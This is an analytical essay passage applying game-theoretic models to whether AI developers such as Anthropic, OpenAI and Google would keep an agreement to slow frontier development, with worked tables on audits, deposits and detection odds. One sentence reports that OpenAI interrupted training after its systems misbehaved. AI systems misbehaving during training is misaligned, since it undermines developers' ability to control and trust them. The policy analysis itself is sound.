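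How much holding back costs a company is unclear. Anthropic's share price rose 16 percent on the day it announced the delay, but a broker also issued a favourable rating that day and the company joined a major stock index. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slowdown could benefit AI companies because each new model costs more than the last. Critics of the proposals say that rules written by the leaders may protect those leaders from competitors. If a joint slowdown freezes the current ranking, leaders could be playing an assurance game while laggards are playing a prisoner's dilemma.

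### What each model predicts

| Model | What the AI case supplies | Prediction | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | Developers that prefer joint restraint to racing alone | Restraint spreads once developers can verify it | A developer races although it knows that all the others have stopped |
| Threshold game | The number of racers the world can tolerate, *k* | *k* developers race, or all do | A lasting split at some other number, with everyone agreeing on the danger |
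| Volunteer's dilemma | Several states able to stop a dangerous project | Each may leave the job to another | States regularly duplicate one another's attacks |
| Truel | One leader and several laggards | Laggards attack the leader | Sabotage falls mainly on weaker developers |
| Double Deterrence Game | A defender that would fight two challengers at once if necessary | Deterring the first challenger also restrains the second | The second acts although the first has held back |
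| War of attrition | Costs that stop when a developer slows down | Surplus developers slow early, and the last two hold out longest | The last two stop as quickly as the others |
| *Racing to the Precipice* | Close rivals and a decisive prize | More rivals usually mean less safety | Safety spending rises as rivals catch up |
| Coalition-proof equilibrium | Two developers that could win together | They break a general agreement as a pair | The agreement survives although both know they could win |
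| Folk theorem with a breach that can win | A rising chance that one breach wins the race | Restraint fails once that chance is too high | Restraint survives although a breach would probably win |
| Monitoring with group penalties | Industry-wide totals instead of individual audits | Restraint fails as membership grows | A large agreement lasts without individual penalties |

Laboratory results most strongly support the rows about which players laggards attack and about pairs that break agreements. In volunteer's dilemma experiments, large groups did better than the formula predicts, and the race experiment with human participants had only two players.

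### Three developers and ten

This example compares an agreement to hold back among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with one among ten developers, some of them Chinese. In each round, a developer gains 1 by racing, and everyone loses 10 if more than *k* developers race. A developer that tries to hold back still races by mistake 10 percent of the time. The table gives the chance of disaster in a round if everyone tries to comply, and the expected loss a developer causes itself by racing deliberately.

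| *k* | Three: disaster by mistake | Three: loss from racing | Ten: disaster by mistake | Ten: loss from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 8.1 | 65% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 2.8% | 1.8 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.1% | **0.1** | 7% | 1.7 |
| 3 | – | – | 1.3% | **0.4** |

Where the loss from racing is above 1, the danger alone deters a developer that expects the others to try to comply. In the bold cases, the danger is not enough, and the developers need a penalty to keep everyone from racing. Accidents are least likely in these cases, so fear restrains developers less when the technology can tolerate more mistakes.

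Better safeguards against mistakes can weaken restraint in the same way. If mistakes happen 1 percent of the time and *k* is 1, the loss from racing falls to 0.2 with three developers and 0.8 with ten, so a developer would race. In the alarm model, by contrast, fewer mistakes made restraint easier because the alarm gave fewer false warnings. Which prediction applies depends on whether developers hold back because they fear disaster or because they fear punishment.

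Where danger does not deter, the quality of audits matters, and so does the chance *e* that the current round is the last because a breach wins the race outright. Suppose winning is worth 20. If the breach does not win, auditors catch the racer with probability *d*, and it forfeits a deposit of 20. Leaving the small expected loss from disaster aside, a developer holds back if

20 × *d* × (1 − *e*) ≥ 1 + 20*e*

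The table gives the largest *e* at which this holds.

| Audits in each round | Three developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, and racing always shows | 21% | 5% |
| One developer, and racing shows half the time | 10% | 0% |
| Every developer, and racing shows half the time | 30% | 30% |
| Every developer, and racing always shows | 48% | 48% |

The number of developers matters only when inspectors cannot audit all of them. Amodei's proposal to give evaluators the same access as employees would bring companies closer to the bottom rows. He would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, but would let regulators decide which companies qualify. Their decision could determine whether an agreement has three members or ten. An American law would not cover Chinese developers in China, so the larger agreement would also need a treaty.

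A bigger prize lowers all these limits. If winning is worth 200 and the deposit stays at 20, the figures in the top row fall to 2.7 and 0.5 percent. A deposit that deters racing while the technology is far off may therefore be too small once a developer gets close.

The disputed speed of an intelligence recursion also affects whether inspectors would catch a breach in time. Suppose they audit one randomly chosen developer a month and always recognise a breach. If a recursion takes one month, a developer that cheats escapes detection 67 percent of the time in a group of three and 90 percent of the time in a group of ten. If it takes six months, those figures fall to 9 and 53 percent.

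Amodei would also ban companies from using a much stronger new model to improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for its own work. A company that decided to cheat would not wait, so the rule alone does not give inspectors extra time, but it does give them a clearer breach to look for.

### Predictions that conflict

The models differ on what a weak state such as Russia would do. In many truels, the weakest player does best by holding its fire while the others fight, because it can still win. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot compete otherwise, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such states might prefer preventive war. If Russia expects to buy or steal a leading model, the truel fits its position better. If it expects to lose whether the United States or China wins, it gains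 nothing by waiting, although it may still hope that China will attack first.

The models also give different predictions of how rivals will respond to Anthropic's delay. In an assurance game, a pause that others can verify encourages them to pause too. In the threshold game with room for one racer, another lab can take the place of a leader that steps back. In Gan's model, rivals follow a small slowdown by one lab only if the prize is large enough, a condition much more likely to hold with three labs than with ten. OpenAI proposed a cap hours after Anthropic's announcement, but this does not show which model is right, since a company in any of these games might call for common rules. OpenAI's training decisions in the following months would be better evidence.

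*Racing to the Precipice* and the all-pay contest differ on whether more competitors make each developer less careful, because losers are harmed by their own carelessness only in the contest. OpenAI had to interrupt its training after its systems misbehaved, long before anyone had won, so carelessness does some harm even to developers that may lose.

Private talks between companies help in the threshold game but can destroy an agreement if two members could win by combining against the rest. A joint slowdown agreed among competitors might also count as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. So far, the companies' best-known proposals have been public essays. In Grandjean and colleagues' experiment, only public messages helped to keep agreements.
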